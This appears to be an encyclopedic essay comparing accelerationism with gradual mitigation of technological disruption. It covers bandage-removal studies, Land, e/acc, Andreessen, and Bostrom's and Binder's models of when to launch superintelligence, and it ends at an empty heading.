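# Accelerationism and Gradual Mitigation: Whether to Take Technological Disruption Quickly or Manage Its Risks Slowly

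## What fast disruption and gradual mitigation each propose

New technologies and large economic changes usually do some harm when they arrive. Workers lose their trades, laws no longer fit what people do, and an invention may bring a danger that nobody has handled before. People who agree on this can still disagree about how fast the change should come. Some want it as fast as possible, because delay postpones the benefits and society will have to go through the disruption anyway. Others want to slow the change or take it in stages, because they expect the harms of a fast one to persist, accumulate or prove irreversible. Much of the recent writing concerns artificial intelligence (AI), but the same disagreement appears in older arguments about free trade and economic reform.

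Accelerationism is the view that societies should speed up technological and social change, even when it is disruptive. The critic Steven Shaviro (2015), in *No Speed Limit*, defines it as the argument that "the only way out is the way through", referring to the hope of exhausting capitalism by following it to its furthest consequences. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement prominent since 2023, wants the fastest possible technological progress, above all in AI, and does not oppose markets. Some accelerationists value the disruption itself because it breaks up an order they want gone, while others think medicines or wealth justify it. Evidence that upheaval rarely produces a better order would badly weaken the case of those who want the upheaval, but would matter much less to those who want the medicines.

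Gradual mitigation means slowing or staging a change so that people can study its risks and reduce its harms along the way. If nobody does that work, slowing down only delays the harm, so a defender of gradual mitigation has to say how people would use the extra time.

### Bans, pauses and the direction of change

"Slowing down" covers several policies. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, includes slowing the whole field, as a fall in funding would; moving people and money from riskier projects to other work; and halting some category of research until there is strong confidence that it is safe.

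A permanent ban aims to keep the technology from ever arriving, while someone who favours gradual mitigation normally expects it to arrive and wants to set the conditions. Grace acknowledges that the two can overlap, because a halt until a system is safe would be permanent for any system that is unsafe by its nature. The difference depends on whether developers could in practice meet the condition for going ahead.

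The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked AI laboratories to pause development of anything more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly, and called for new systems of auditing. The mitigation lies in the auditing, since a six-month pause alone would only have delayed the same events.

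Someone can want slower change without disliking the technology. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, would support slower innovation to let society adapt, according to Mint's *Stop panicking about AI. Start preparing* (2026). The article itself argues instead that getting developers around the world to stop is a fantasy, but that the lag between invention and everyday use gives society time anyway. Commercial electricity dates from the 1880s, for example, but factories took 40 to 50 years to turn it into productivity gains.

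Invention and diffusion can move at different speeds, so a government could leave research alone while phasing in firms' use of the results. This helps with harms that come from wide use, such as lost jobs, but does little about dangers that arise in the laboratory, such as the escape of a modified virus.

Pace also differs from direction. Two countries could do biology equally fast, one working mostly on vaccines and the other mostly on making viruses spread more easily. Supporters of differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, want to change the mix and may be content with the overall pace. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* criticizes e/acc mainly over direction, arguing that people who treat technological progress as inevitable give up the democratic choice of where it goes.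 That objection would stand even if the fast route did no damage.

### The bandage comparison

A familiar defence of speed compares disruption to a bandage that has to come off and so should be pulled off fast. *Accelerationism*, an anonymous post on a small pro-degrowth blog, applies the comparison to social collapse. If the suffering is "coming anyway", the reasoning goes, people should rip off the band-aid and start rebuilding. The post leans against accelerationism in the end, but it states the condition that most people who use the comparison leave out, which is that the suffering can't be avoided.

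Taken literally, the advice has some experimental support. *Fast versus slow bandaid removal* (Furyk, O'Kane and colleagues, 2009), published among the Christmas articles of *The Medical Journal of Australia*, reports a randomised trial with 65 healthy medical students. Each student wore medium-sized plasters on both sides of the body, on the upper arm, on the back of the hand and just above the ankle. The researchers removed the plasters on one side in a single rapid movement and those on the other over two seconds, randomising which side and which method came first. The students rated the pain from 0 to 10 right after each removal. The mean was 0.92 for fast removal and 1.58 for slow, a difference of 0.66 that chance would very rarely produce (P < 0.001).

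Fast removal hurt less, though both pain scores were near the bottom of the scale and "slow" meant two seconds. The students also knew which method they were getting. Three quarters of them had expected slow removal to hurt more, and those students tended to report a larger difference in favor of fast removal. The more serious limit, which Furyk and colleagues acknowledge, is that the volunteers had no wounds, so the result does not apply to patients who do, least of all to those with chronic wounds and ulcers that stick to the dressing.

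The psychologist Dan Ariely recalls in *A Modified Introduction to “Irrationally Yours”* (2015) that an exploding flare left him with third-degree burns over about 70 percent of his body when he was 17. In an account on PBS, he describes how his bandages stuck to raw flesh and nurses ripped them off every day. The nurses insisted that this was the best way, but he came to believe that they were wrong. He advises removing bandages slowly, starting with the most painful parts.

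His evidence comes from *Combining Experiences Over Time* (Ariely, 1998). He first asked eighteen medical staff at a burn centre, and 89 percent thought patients remembered less pain overall when it was more intense but shorter. He then applied heat to the forearms of twenty healthy volunteers for 10 or 14 seconds at a time and had them rate the overall pain of each episode as soon as it ended. When the temperature stayed constant, the extra four seconds had little effect on the ratings, while a higher temperature raised them a great deal. Volunteers rated patterns that ended hot as more painful than the same patterns reversed, though the total heat was the same. A second experiment with mechanical pressure gave similar results. When volunteers in that experiment rated their pain only at the end, a model that added up pain moment by moment explained 16 percent of the variation in their ratings,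 while a model based on the peak, the ending, the rate of change and a few similar features explained 38 percent.

If the memory of pain depends much more on intensity than on length, patients should remember a long, mild dressing removal as less painful than a short, intense one. This is a reasonable inference, but Ariely did not test it on dressings or on burn patients. The case for slow removal also depends on choosing to minimise remembered pain, which Ariely does because patients' fears and later decisions follow from what they remember. Someone who cared about the suffering in each moment might not accept the longer treatment.

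The two results do not contradict each other. Furyk's team pulled plasters off intact skin, while Ariely was reasoning about open wounds. Both groups of volunteers rated the pain just after it had stopped, so the results do not differ because one group was remembering pain and the other was experiencing it. Even taken literally, then, the image of pulling off a plaster supports speed only for a patient with little wrong underneath.

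### Five assumptions behind the comparison

Pulling a plaster off healthy skin is also a special case in five other ways: the pain is unavoidable, pulling fast does not increase the total, the pain ends, the patient survives, and the person who feels the pain is the one who benefits from the healed arm. Applying the comparison to a whole society assumes that all five hold there too, which accelerationists and gradualists dispute.

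Grace denies that the world has to follow a fixed technological path. Her examples include human cloning, which countries have barely pursued even without an agreement among them, and vaccines against strep A bacteria, for which the American drug regulator barred human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. She offers these as guesses about which technologies had large value. They show that restraint happens, but not that it would last where a lead promises enormous commercial and military rewards. The vaccine example also supports the accelerationist side, because by her figure strep A kills 500,000 people a year, so restraint meant to prevent harm may also cause it.

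Whether faster disruption adds to the total harm depends partly on how long displaced workers wait for retraining. Suppose a million people lose their jobs and the country can retrain 100,000 a year. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, hardly anyone waits. If they all come at once, the average wait is five years, for a total of five million person-years out of work. *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, studies AI adoption with a similar model, in which displaced workers enter a retraining pipeline of limited capacity. *We Can Choose Not to Let AI Destroy Us* (2026), published in The Bulwark, makes a similar argument from ecology, that complex systems adapt to slow change and break under shocks. Its writer is therefore worried by white-collar job losses over five or ten years that would not worry him over twenty.

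However, slower disruption does not help workers who have no other jobs to move into. Chicago Booth's *Industrial Revolution to AI* (2026) lists speed among the things that make adjustment hard, but it also describes about two million American men who left the workforce over 25 years of gradual manufacturing decline, with no neighbouring industry ready to hire them.

Each side doubts that the other's approach would end the pain. Gradualists doubt that a disrupted society heals by itself, while Shaviro thinks society cannot heal under the present arrangement. In his account, crises under capitalism no longer reach a turning point. After the crash of 2008, the American government rescued the large banks, and they went back to the practices that had caused it, which prepared the same crisis on a larger scale. For an accelerationist of his kind, going slowly means prolonging the pain indefinitely.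 This is a reason to want the crises to end, but Shaviro gives little evidence that acceleration would end them.

The comparison with pulling off a plaster leaves out the worst outcomes, since pulling off a plaster doesn't kill anyone. Some people who want to slow AI fear that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work) might cause an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently destroy most of the value of its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison with a risky operation for an otherwise fatal illness is fairer to both sides, because the patient could die from the operation or from the illness while waiting.

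The last assumption is the most clearly false, because the people who bear the pain of disruption are not always the ones who benefit. In The Bulwark's example, a firm replaces a tenth of its workforce with AI and its owner grows richer, while the workers lose their pay and other businesses lose those workers as customers. Delay also affects people differently. Grace has met people who want speed because they expect AI to bring very long lives. In their view, a slightly later arrival would be fine for future generations, but people alive now might die just before it. Control may matter as well as pain. Ariely found his daily treatment somewhat more bearable on the one day when a nurse let him have some say in how it went.

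### Risk, persons and time

To argue about survival, both sides need a way to measure danger over time. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a bad event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the event has just under a 10 percent chance of happening within ten years and about a 40 percent chance within fifty.

A state risk is a danger that grows with the time spent in some condition, such as living in a world with nuclear weapons ready to launch. A transition risk comes from taking a particular step, such as giving a new drug to the first human volunteers. Waiting another year does not in itself make the first dose more dangerous, and better preparation can make it safer.

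A simple formula shows how the two pull against each other. Suppose a new technology would end a background danger with hazard rate h, but introducing it carries a one-off risk p of catastrophe, which falls as people prepare. The chance of coming through safely after waiting T years is

(1 − h)^T × (1 − p(T)).

If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year and a step now carries a 10 percent risk, waiting another year improves the odds only if that year's preparation lowers the 10 percent by more than about 0.09 percentage points. If the background danger is 1 percent a year, preparation has to lower the risk by about ten times as much. Most of the disagreement is about these numbers and whether the new technology would end the background danger at all. This calculation also counts only humanity's survival, so it leaves out everyone who dies of ordinary causes during the wait.

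How much those deaths matter depends on whose welfare counts. Someone with a person-affecting view judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist, which in this debate mainly means people alive now. Someone with an impersonal view also counts the welfare of all possible future people, whether or not they come to exist. If a delay led to the deaths of ten thousand people alive now but slightly raised the chance that humanity survives to the year 3000, the first person would count the deaths and give no weight to lives that might otherwise never begin. The second would weigh the deaths against a small increase in the chance of a very large number of lives, and might accept the delay. Both would regard human extinction as a disaster, but the first would do so only because of what it would do to the people alive at the time.

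Pure time preference is a separate way of favouring the present. It means giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later, not because it is uncertain or its recipients will be richer. At a rate of 2 percent a year, relief from pain sixty years from now counts for about 30 percent of the same relief today. A child alive now may well live to feel that relief, so a person-affecting view without time preference gives it full weight. Someone who cares only about people now living can therefore still have reason to consider effects decades ahead.

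## Why accelerationists welcome disruption

In an 1848 speech, Karl Marx said he favoured free trade because it was destructive. He argued that tariffs were conservative, while free trade broke up old nationalities, pushed the conflict between workers and owners to its extreme and so hastened revolution. Accelerationists still quote the speech, though they disagree about what the destruction should achieve. Some want it to bring down capitalism and others want more capitalism. The British philosopher Nick Land, who has influenced both camps, thinks the destruction has no purpose beyond itself.

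### From Deleuze and Guattari to Nick Land

The modern schools start from a remark in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari. Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism keeps loosening the customs and family ties that give people's desires a fixed shape, and then constrains those desires again. They called the loosening deterritorialization. The economist Samir Amin had advised poor countries to withdraw from the world market, but Deleuze and Guattari asked whether the revolutionary path might be to go further into it, and proposed to "accelerate the process", a phrase they took from Nietzsche. They hoped capitalism could not survive if the loosening were complete.

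Benjamin Noys, the critic who named accelerationism and opposes it, points out in *Malign Velocities* (2014) that the remark is a few lines long and mostly questions, and that the rest of the book it comes from suggests other routes. He suggests that the French writers of the 1970s were reacting to the defeated hopes of May 1968. If capitalism could absorb every protest, perhaps only capitalism itself was strong enough to break it. Jean-François Lyotard went further in *Libidinal Economy* (1974), claiming that English workers had taken a masochistic enjoyment in the destruction of their bodies in mines and factories. He lost most of his friends on the left over this, and later called the book his "evil book".

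Noys first defined accelerationism, in a passage that Monoskop reproduces, as an exotic variant of *la politique du pire*, the politics of "the worse the better". Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) quotes Mark Fisher, a critic who had worked with Land and was among those Noys had in mind, as saying that it meant speeding up only the processes that capitalism has to obstruct. Fisher denied that it meant speeding up everything in capitalism in the hope of a collapse. A violent far-right movement also calls itself accelerationist, but its members commit attacks to set off racial conflict and social collapse, which none of the schools described here proposes.

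In the 1990s Land led a group at the University of Warwick that mixed Deleuze and Guattari with science fiction and electronic music. His position, which he restated in 2017 in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, rests on a contrast between two kinds of feedback. A thermostat turns the heating off when a room gets too warm, which keeps the temperature roughly steady. Land argues that capitalism amplifies change instead, because commerce and industry drive each other on. Sales pay for better machines, the machines make more goods to sell, and each round makes the next one bigger. In his account, the process grows in order to grow, and mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

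Land sees no difference between destroying capitalism and intensifying it. He also thinks acceleration uses up the time people need to think about it, so public debate about it begins just when it is too late to act. He gives no measure of how fast that time is shrinking.

### The left-wing manifesto of 2013

Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek tried to reclaim accelerationism for the left in *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. In their view, a capitalist economy may move fast, but only in profitable directions, while acceleration includes choosing the direction. They want to repurpose the existing infrastructure of production, finance and logistics for common ends rather than smash it, and to replace the market with economic planning. They cite Project Cybersyn,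 a Chilean experiment in using computers to help run an economy, which they concede failed because of political and technological constraints.

Williams and Srnicek also argue that capitalism now holds technology back. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day, but people got longer hours, patent wars and slightly better gadgets. The complaint about working hours has aged better than the one about gadgets, since private firms have since built large language models. Williams and Srnicek want more technology because they think the left needs it to win social conflicts, but they insist that it is "never sufficient without socio-political action".

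Land answers that the project is impossible because anything able to sustain acceleration is by its nature capital. This settles the matter by definition. The Soviet Union industrialised very quickly in the 1930s without private owners. Land would have to call that capital too, but a socialist need not object to capital in that broad sense.

### Effective accelerationism and Andreessen's manifesto

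Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, launched effective accelerationism on Twitter in May 2022 under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis welcomed the movement as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, which helps explain its appeal to people who felt the public had turned against their work.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base the movement on physics. They start with dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. They infer that futures are more probable when matter in them captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, life does this, intelligence helps life do it better, and firms and states do it on a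 larger scale. Capitalism steers resources to whichever of them do it best. They conclude that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe".

The physics supports less than this. The theorem they invoke compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running exactly backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ,

where σ is the entropy produced, in suitable units. A process that produces ten units is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. So processes that dissipate a lot are hard to undo. It does not follow that the most dissipative future is the likeliest one, since many other things decide which processes get started and how fast they run.

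Even if the physics were right, it would not establish what people should want, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the notes. Suppose a doctor declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but nobody would accept that as a reason to withhold treatment.

The two writers also have an argument for leaving technology to the market that does not depend on thermodynamics. They cite a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher that the average fitness of a population rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They argue that regulation makes firms and technologies more alike and so slows improvement. This is reasonable for restaurants or software firms, where bad variants fail and good ones spread. But selection requires survivors, and an experiment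 that harms everybody at once leaves no other population from which to pick a better version.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, leaves out most of the physics. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) ends with a list of "patron saints" that includes both Land and Beff Jezos. Andreessen borrows the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land but reverses its meaning, since he holds that the machine serves people. He scarcely admits that it does harm. He calls the claim that technology takes jobs a lie, and argues that in a properly free market comparative advantage guarantees high employment. Comparative advantage means that even someone worse than others at everything can gain by specialising and trading. But it doesn't guarantee that the trade will pay a living wage, or that a dismissed worker will find a new speciality quickly.

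Andreessen's best-known claim is that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI would have prevented, and that these deaths are "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) replied by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in medicine, and what about the lives that AI might end. The second question is harder for Andreessen, because if withholding a technology that would have saved people is murder, releasing one that kills people whom more testing would have saved is at least as bad. His principle then requires comparing the two death tolls, which depends on estimates of how soon AI would deliver cures and how dangerous it is.

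By late 2025, few people on the left still called themselves accelerationists, according to *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025), which places effective accelerationism in the upper levels of the corporate world. One prominent supporter, Marc Andreessen, is an official adviser to the White House, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a recorded conversation between its two founders. This is evidence of access and continued interest, but it doesn't show how many people hold the thermodynamic doctrine, which Andreessen himself hardly uses.

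### The argument that old institutions yield only to disruption

Andreessen, Williams and Srnicek all complain that institutions hold society back. Andreessen blames regulators, bureaucracies and universities, while Williams and Srnicek, in their 2013 manifesto, blame the institutions of capitalism. Either side could use the following version of the argument.

1. Existing institutions stand in the way of a much better society.
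2. They absorb or outlast gradual reform.
3. A large enough disruption would break them.
4. What replaced them would be better by enough to justify the harm.

Accelerationists argue that people who want a better society should speed up disruption. Blaze Media, a conservative American outlet, says they favour the most alienating features of capitalism, such as automation, because they think only those are powerful enough to overcome the inertia of the present.

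An institution that people call an obstacle usually blocks harmful things as well as useful ones. A drug regulator that holds up a good vaccine also holds up bad ones, and breaking the regulator would let both through.

Gradual reform has a better record than the argument implies. In a passage quoted by 3:AM Magazine, Noys points out that Marx supported workers who fought for a shorter working day. In 1847 a British law limited the factory day to ten hours for women and young people. A follower of Lyotard could say that capitalism absorbed the reform, since it survived, but those workers still had shorter days.

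The accelerationists' own examples give reason to doubt that a large disruption breaks institutions. The banks Shaviro discusses survived the crash of 2008, and Williams and Srnicek add that governments pressed on with privatisation and austerity, partly because the left had no alternative ready. If they are right, a crisis helps whoever is organised when it comes, often the people who already hold power.

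Noys mainly criticises the hope that something better will follow. Marx did not argue that factory conditions should get worse so that workers would have to revolt, and Noys thinks accelerationists who expect the worst to produce the good have misread Marx. Worse conditions can also leave people with less money, time and health to organise. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) quotes the philosopher Alain Badiou, who worried in 2007 about destroying the old without "a new creation", and treats accelerationism as a response to the 2008 crisis. Williams and Srnicek largely agree with Noys on this point. They call it naive to expect people to spontaneously invent a new economy after a revolution, so they want a plan first.

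Better institutions have sometimes followed a disaster, so upheaval may sometimes help. But an accelerationist who relies on that needs to explain why this disruption would turn out well, and showing that the present order is bad doesn't explain it.

### The argument that progress cannot be stopped

The argument that the technology is coming anyway is popular because it seems to spare people the value judgment of whether it should come.

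1. Competition drives firms and states to develop any technology that gives them an advantage.
2. No authority understands the process well enough to stop it.
3. Resistance can therefore only postpone a technology or move it elsewhere.
4. Postponement costs something and prevents no harm.

So people should stop resisting. Techdirt reports the slogan version, "accelerate or die".

Competitive pressure is real, but other pressures can outweigh it. Andreessen unintentionally gives an example. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear power stations by the year 2000, and the country did not build them. Andreessen blames "bad ideas" that "effectively outlawed fission" and calls the failure perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Whether or not he is right about the cause, he believes that opponents held back a valuable technology for decades in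 the richest country in the world. An accelerationist can reply that France built its reactors anyway, so American opposition limited the use of nuclear power without preventing its invention. That is a fair reply, but many harms depend on how much a technology is used.

Jezos and bayeslord make the fullest case that control must fail. They argue that regulators work from simple models and that information about a complex economy decays on its way up the hierarchy, so steering the whole system is practically impossible. This is a good objection to a government that tries to plan every price, but it has less force against a simple limit. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without a model of how the air moves, and Land's own essay uses it as an example of a device that keeps a system within bounds. Firms, unlike air, look for ways round a limit, so regulating them is harder and control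 will be imperfect, but it is still possible. And if the economy is too complex for anyone to foresee the effects of intervening, we can't assume that leaving it alone will go well.

Delaying a technology that is certain to arrive can still prevent harm if people use the time to prepare. Even when the harm can't be prevented, postponing it is worthwhile in many cases, just as it is worthwhile to extend the life of a patient over eighty.

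The argument that progress can't be stopped also fits badly with the campaigning that usually goes with it. If the argument is right, opponents of progress are harmless and nobody needs a manifesto against them. Andreessen seems to see this, since he quotes the physicist David Deutsch's view that the future is not predetermined. His charge of murder also makes sense only if people can slow AI down. He could say that resistance only delays progress, but then he has to defend the claim that the delay does no good. Land is more consistent, because he mostly describes what he thinks is happening. He expects accelerationism in its "colder variants" to laugh when people finally demand that something be done.

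### The argument that growth solves the problems it creates

Andreessen makes this argument most directly. Unlike the other two, it promises that things will get better for ordinary people without a collapse first.

1. In the long run only technology can keep living standards rising, because populations are shrinking and natural resources have limits.
2. Technology solved the great material problems of the past.
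3. More technology will also solve the problems that new technology causes, and will do so in time.

Slowing technology therefore takes away the cure along with the disease.

Most economists believe something close to the claim about living standards, though a country also needs working courts, schools and tax offices to benefit much from an invention.

Andreessen's history is more selective. He credits technology with solving starvation through the Green Revolution, darkness through electric light, and pandemics through vaccines. These are large achievements, but a list of successes can't show how often technology fails. The list also leaves out politics. A vaccine ends an epidemic only when somebody pays for it and enough people receive it. Williams and Srnicek make the same point when they deny that technology is ever sufficient.

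His best example of growth reducing the pollution it causes is that Americans emit less carbon per person than they did a hundred years ago. But the American population has roughly tripled since then, so total emissions are far higher, and warming depends on the total. His nuclear example is also a difficulty for his argument, because by his own account the remedy for carbon emissions has existed for decades and society did not use it.

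The weakest step in this argument is the inference that because past problems were solved, future ones will be solved in time. Earlier problems left people alive to solve them, as when coal smoke killed many Londoners and the survivors changed their fuel. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors to do this, so past recoveries are weak evidence about it. Growth might still make such a catastrophe less likely by funding protection, but that claim needs a separate argument.

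### What the suffering is for

In Marx's speech, free trade hastens revolution by making people suffer, and any politics of "the worse the better" also treats suffering as a means. Someone who holds this view has a reason to oppose helping those people, because a displaced worker with a decent pension is less likely to revolt. This version of accelerationism therefore conflicts directly with gradual mitigation, whatever the pace of change.

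Williams and Srnicek want to get rid of suffering. They want machines to do the work so that people can work less, and they would lose nothing if the transition were painless. Andreessen also sees harm as a side effect, where he admits it at all. He sees no conflict between capitalist profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, though he rejects a universal basic income, which he says would turn people into zoo animals. A gradualist could bargain with any of them over pensions, retraining or safety testing, since none of those would defeat the purpose of acceleration.

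Land gives human suffering no weight, because he thinks the process does not exist for the sake of its human hosts. Jezos and bayeslord come close to this when they say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars. They don't wish anyone harm, and they expect civilisation to flourish, but they don't require it to be human. Andreessen counts Beff Jezos among his patron saints, yet his own case for speed depends on preventing human deaths. Suppose an AI cured cancer and some years later replaced humanity with conscious machines that spread across the galaxy. That would be a disaster by Andreessen's standard but might count as a success for Jezos and bayeslord.

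## The cost of waiting for people alive today

Andreessen says that slowing AI would kill people, but he does not estimate how many, or how many AI itself might kill. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to give people now alive the longest and best lives they can expect. He adopts this person-affecting view for this analysis and leaves the impersonal view for later work. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best time to launch is within a few years, even at a substantial risk of killing everyone.

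### The operation and the illness

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. He rejects some critics' comparison to Russian roulette because it treats doing nothing as safe. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing chance each day of a fatal heart attack. The surgery is far more dangerous than a single day of waiting, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die in the meantime.

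Bostrom puts ordinary mortality at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, delaying it by a month would mean about five million more deaths.

A catastrophe would kill far more people than a delay but might not happen, so the comparison has to use expected deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, roughly as many as occur from ordinary causes in sixteen months. By this count, a year's delay saves more people than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. But this treats a death at 95 the same as a death at 5, so Bostrom's models count years of life instead.

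The comparison with surgery makes waiting look more dangerous than it is for most people. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person, by Bostrom's own estimate, has about forty years. Surgeons also know the death rate from thousands of earlier operations, and no such record exists for superintelligence. A failed bypass operation kills only the patient, while a failed attempt at superintelligence could kill everyone.

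### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At a constant death rate, expected remaining life is one divided by the rate, or about 1,400 years in this case.

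If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. When x is 97 percent, the remaining 3 percent chance of 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people already have.

The limit is high because it assumes a very large gain in lifespan. If a successful launch added only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to about 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if each year after the launch were also twice as good as a year now. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to someone who expects superintelligence to cure some cancers but not to stop ageing.

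Bostrom's tables label these limits "acceptable" risk. But in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he replied that calling 97 percent acceptable could be highly misleading. He said the model shows only that launching would increase life expectancy under the given assumptions, and that it leaves out many things that matter.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The model of this choice needs four quantities:

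- m0 is the annual death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the annual death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p0 is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the speed at which safety work reduces that chance, so that a launch after t years has a risk of p0 e^(−rt). If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

The expected remaining years of life, if the launch happens after t years, are

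E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t))/m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt))/m1.

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

c = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The best delay is the time it takes for the risk to fall from p0 to c:

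t* = (1/r) ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and launching immediately is best.

When risk falls by 10 percent a year, c is about 18.6 percent. At that level of risk, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, adding 27.5 years to life expectancy, plus the year of waiting itself. But 2.5 percent of people would die before the launch, which would reduce life expectancy by 28.5 years. The gain and the loss are equal at this point, and waiting any longer would lower life expectancy overall.

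If launching today carries a 5 percent risk of killing everyone, people should launch at once. If the risk is 20 percent, they should wait about eight months, and if it is 50 percent, about nine years and four months. In both cases where they wait, the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent by the time they launch.

The eight-month wait hardly matters by the model's own standard, since it adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. At 50 percent, the wait raises life expectancy much more, from 700 years to about 910.

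Slow safety progress can also favour an early launch. In the model, if the risk today is 50 percent and safety work halves it every year, the best delay is 3.9 years. If safety work reduces the same risk by only 1 percent a year, launching immediately is best, because people would die of old age long before the risk fell much. But if the risk is 99 percent and safety work achieves nothing, never launching is best.

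In the basic version of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk at which people should launch stays at 18.6 percent while the actual risk keeps falling towards it. Rerunning the model every year would therefore not postpone the launch forever, as one reader had worried it would. The same reader found an error in the published table of delays, which lists a wait of 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk that falls 1 percent a year. The correct figure is 31.4 years.

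### The same calculation for humanity's survival

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Binder published in 2021, which is about the survival of humanity instead of the lifespans of individuals. It is the earlier formula for coming through safely, (1 − h)^T × (1 − p(T)), written in continuous time, with h as the background hazard rate of extinction and p as the risk of the launch. It is best to wait until another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by no more, in proportion, than the background danger lowers humanity's chance of lasting that year. With risk falling at rate r, that happens when the launch risk reaches

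h/(h + r).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's expression for c. If we ignore the small death rate after a successful launch, the only difference is that Bostrom uses an individual's yearly chance of dying, which is far higher than the yearly chance of human extinction that Binder uses. If the background extinction risk is 0.1 percent a year and launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch in Binder's model is when the launch risk is just under 1 percent. A launch risk that starts at 20 percent takes about 29 years to fall that far, compared with a wait of eight months in Bostrom's model.

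Binder's model also implies that developers who mainly want to save themselves will launch too early from humanity's point of view. Suppose a government thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, and that superintelligence would protect it. It would launch once the risk fell to almost 9 percent. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 15 percent to 8 percent could then make things worse for humanity, because the government would launch immediately instead of working on safety for several more years.

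### Time preference, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then adds three complications to the basic model. The table shows how they affect the best delay when risk falls by 10 percent a year. Each row includes the complications from the rows above it.

| Assumption | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% pure time preference | no delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
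| Life after launch is twice as good | no delay | no delay | 6.7 years |
| Aversion to risk | no delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Pure time preference favours caution because most of the extra years are centuries away. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years counts for only about 33, while the 40 years people already have count for 18. This discounting alone lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 97 percent to 44 percent when the choice is between now and never.

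When life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, impatience can instead favor launching sooner, because each year of delay also postpones the better life. But even an unlimited improvement would not justify launching however high the risk, since launching too early could mean never getting that life at all. With a 3 percent time preference and risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile whenever the risk is above about 34 percent, however good life would be after a successful launch.

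Bostrom also allows for extra years mattering less to someone who already has many. He uses a figure from health economics which implies that doubling a lifespan makes it about 67 percent more valuable. Someone with these preferences is only fairly mildly averse to risk. Leaving time preference aside, if they had 40 years left, they would accept a coin toss between dying immediately and living another 103 years. Many people would refuse, and under the model they should wait longer.

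Prioritarianism gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. According to Bostrom, it would shorten the delay, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a gamble.

### Quick development and a short pause

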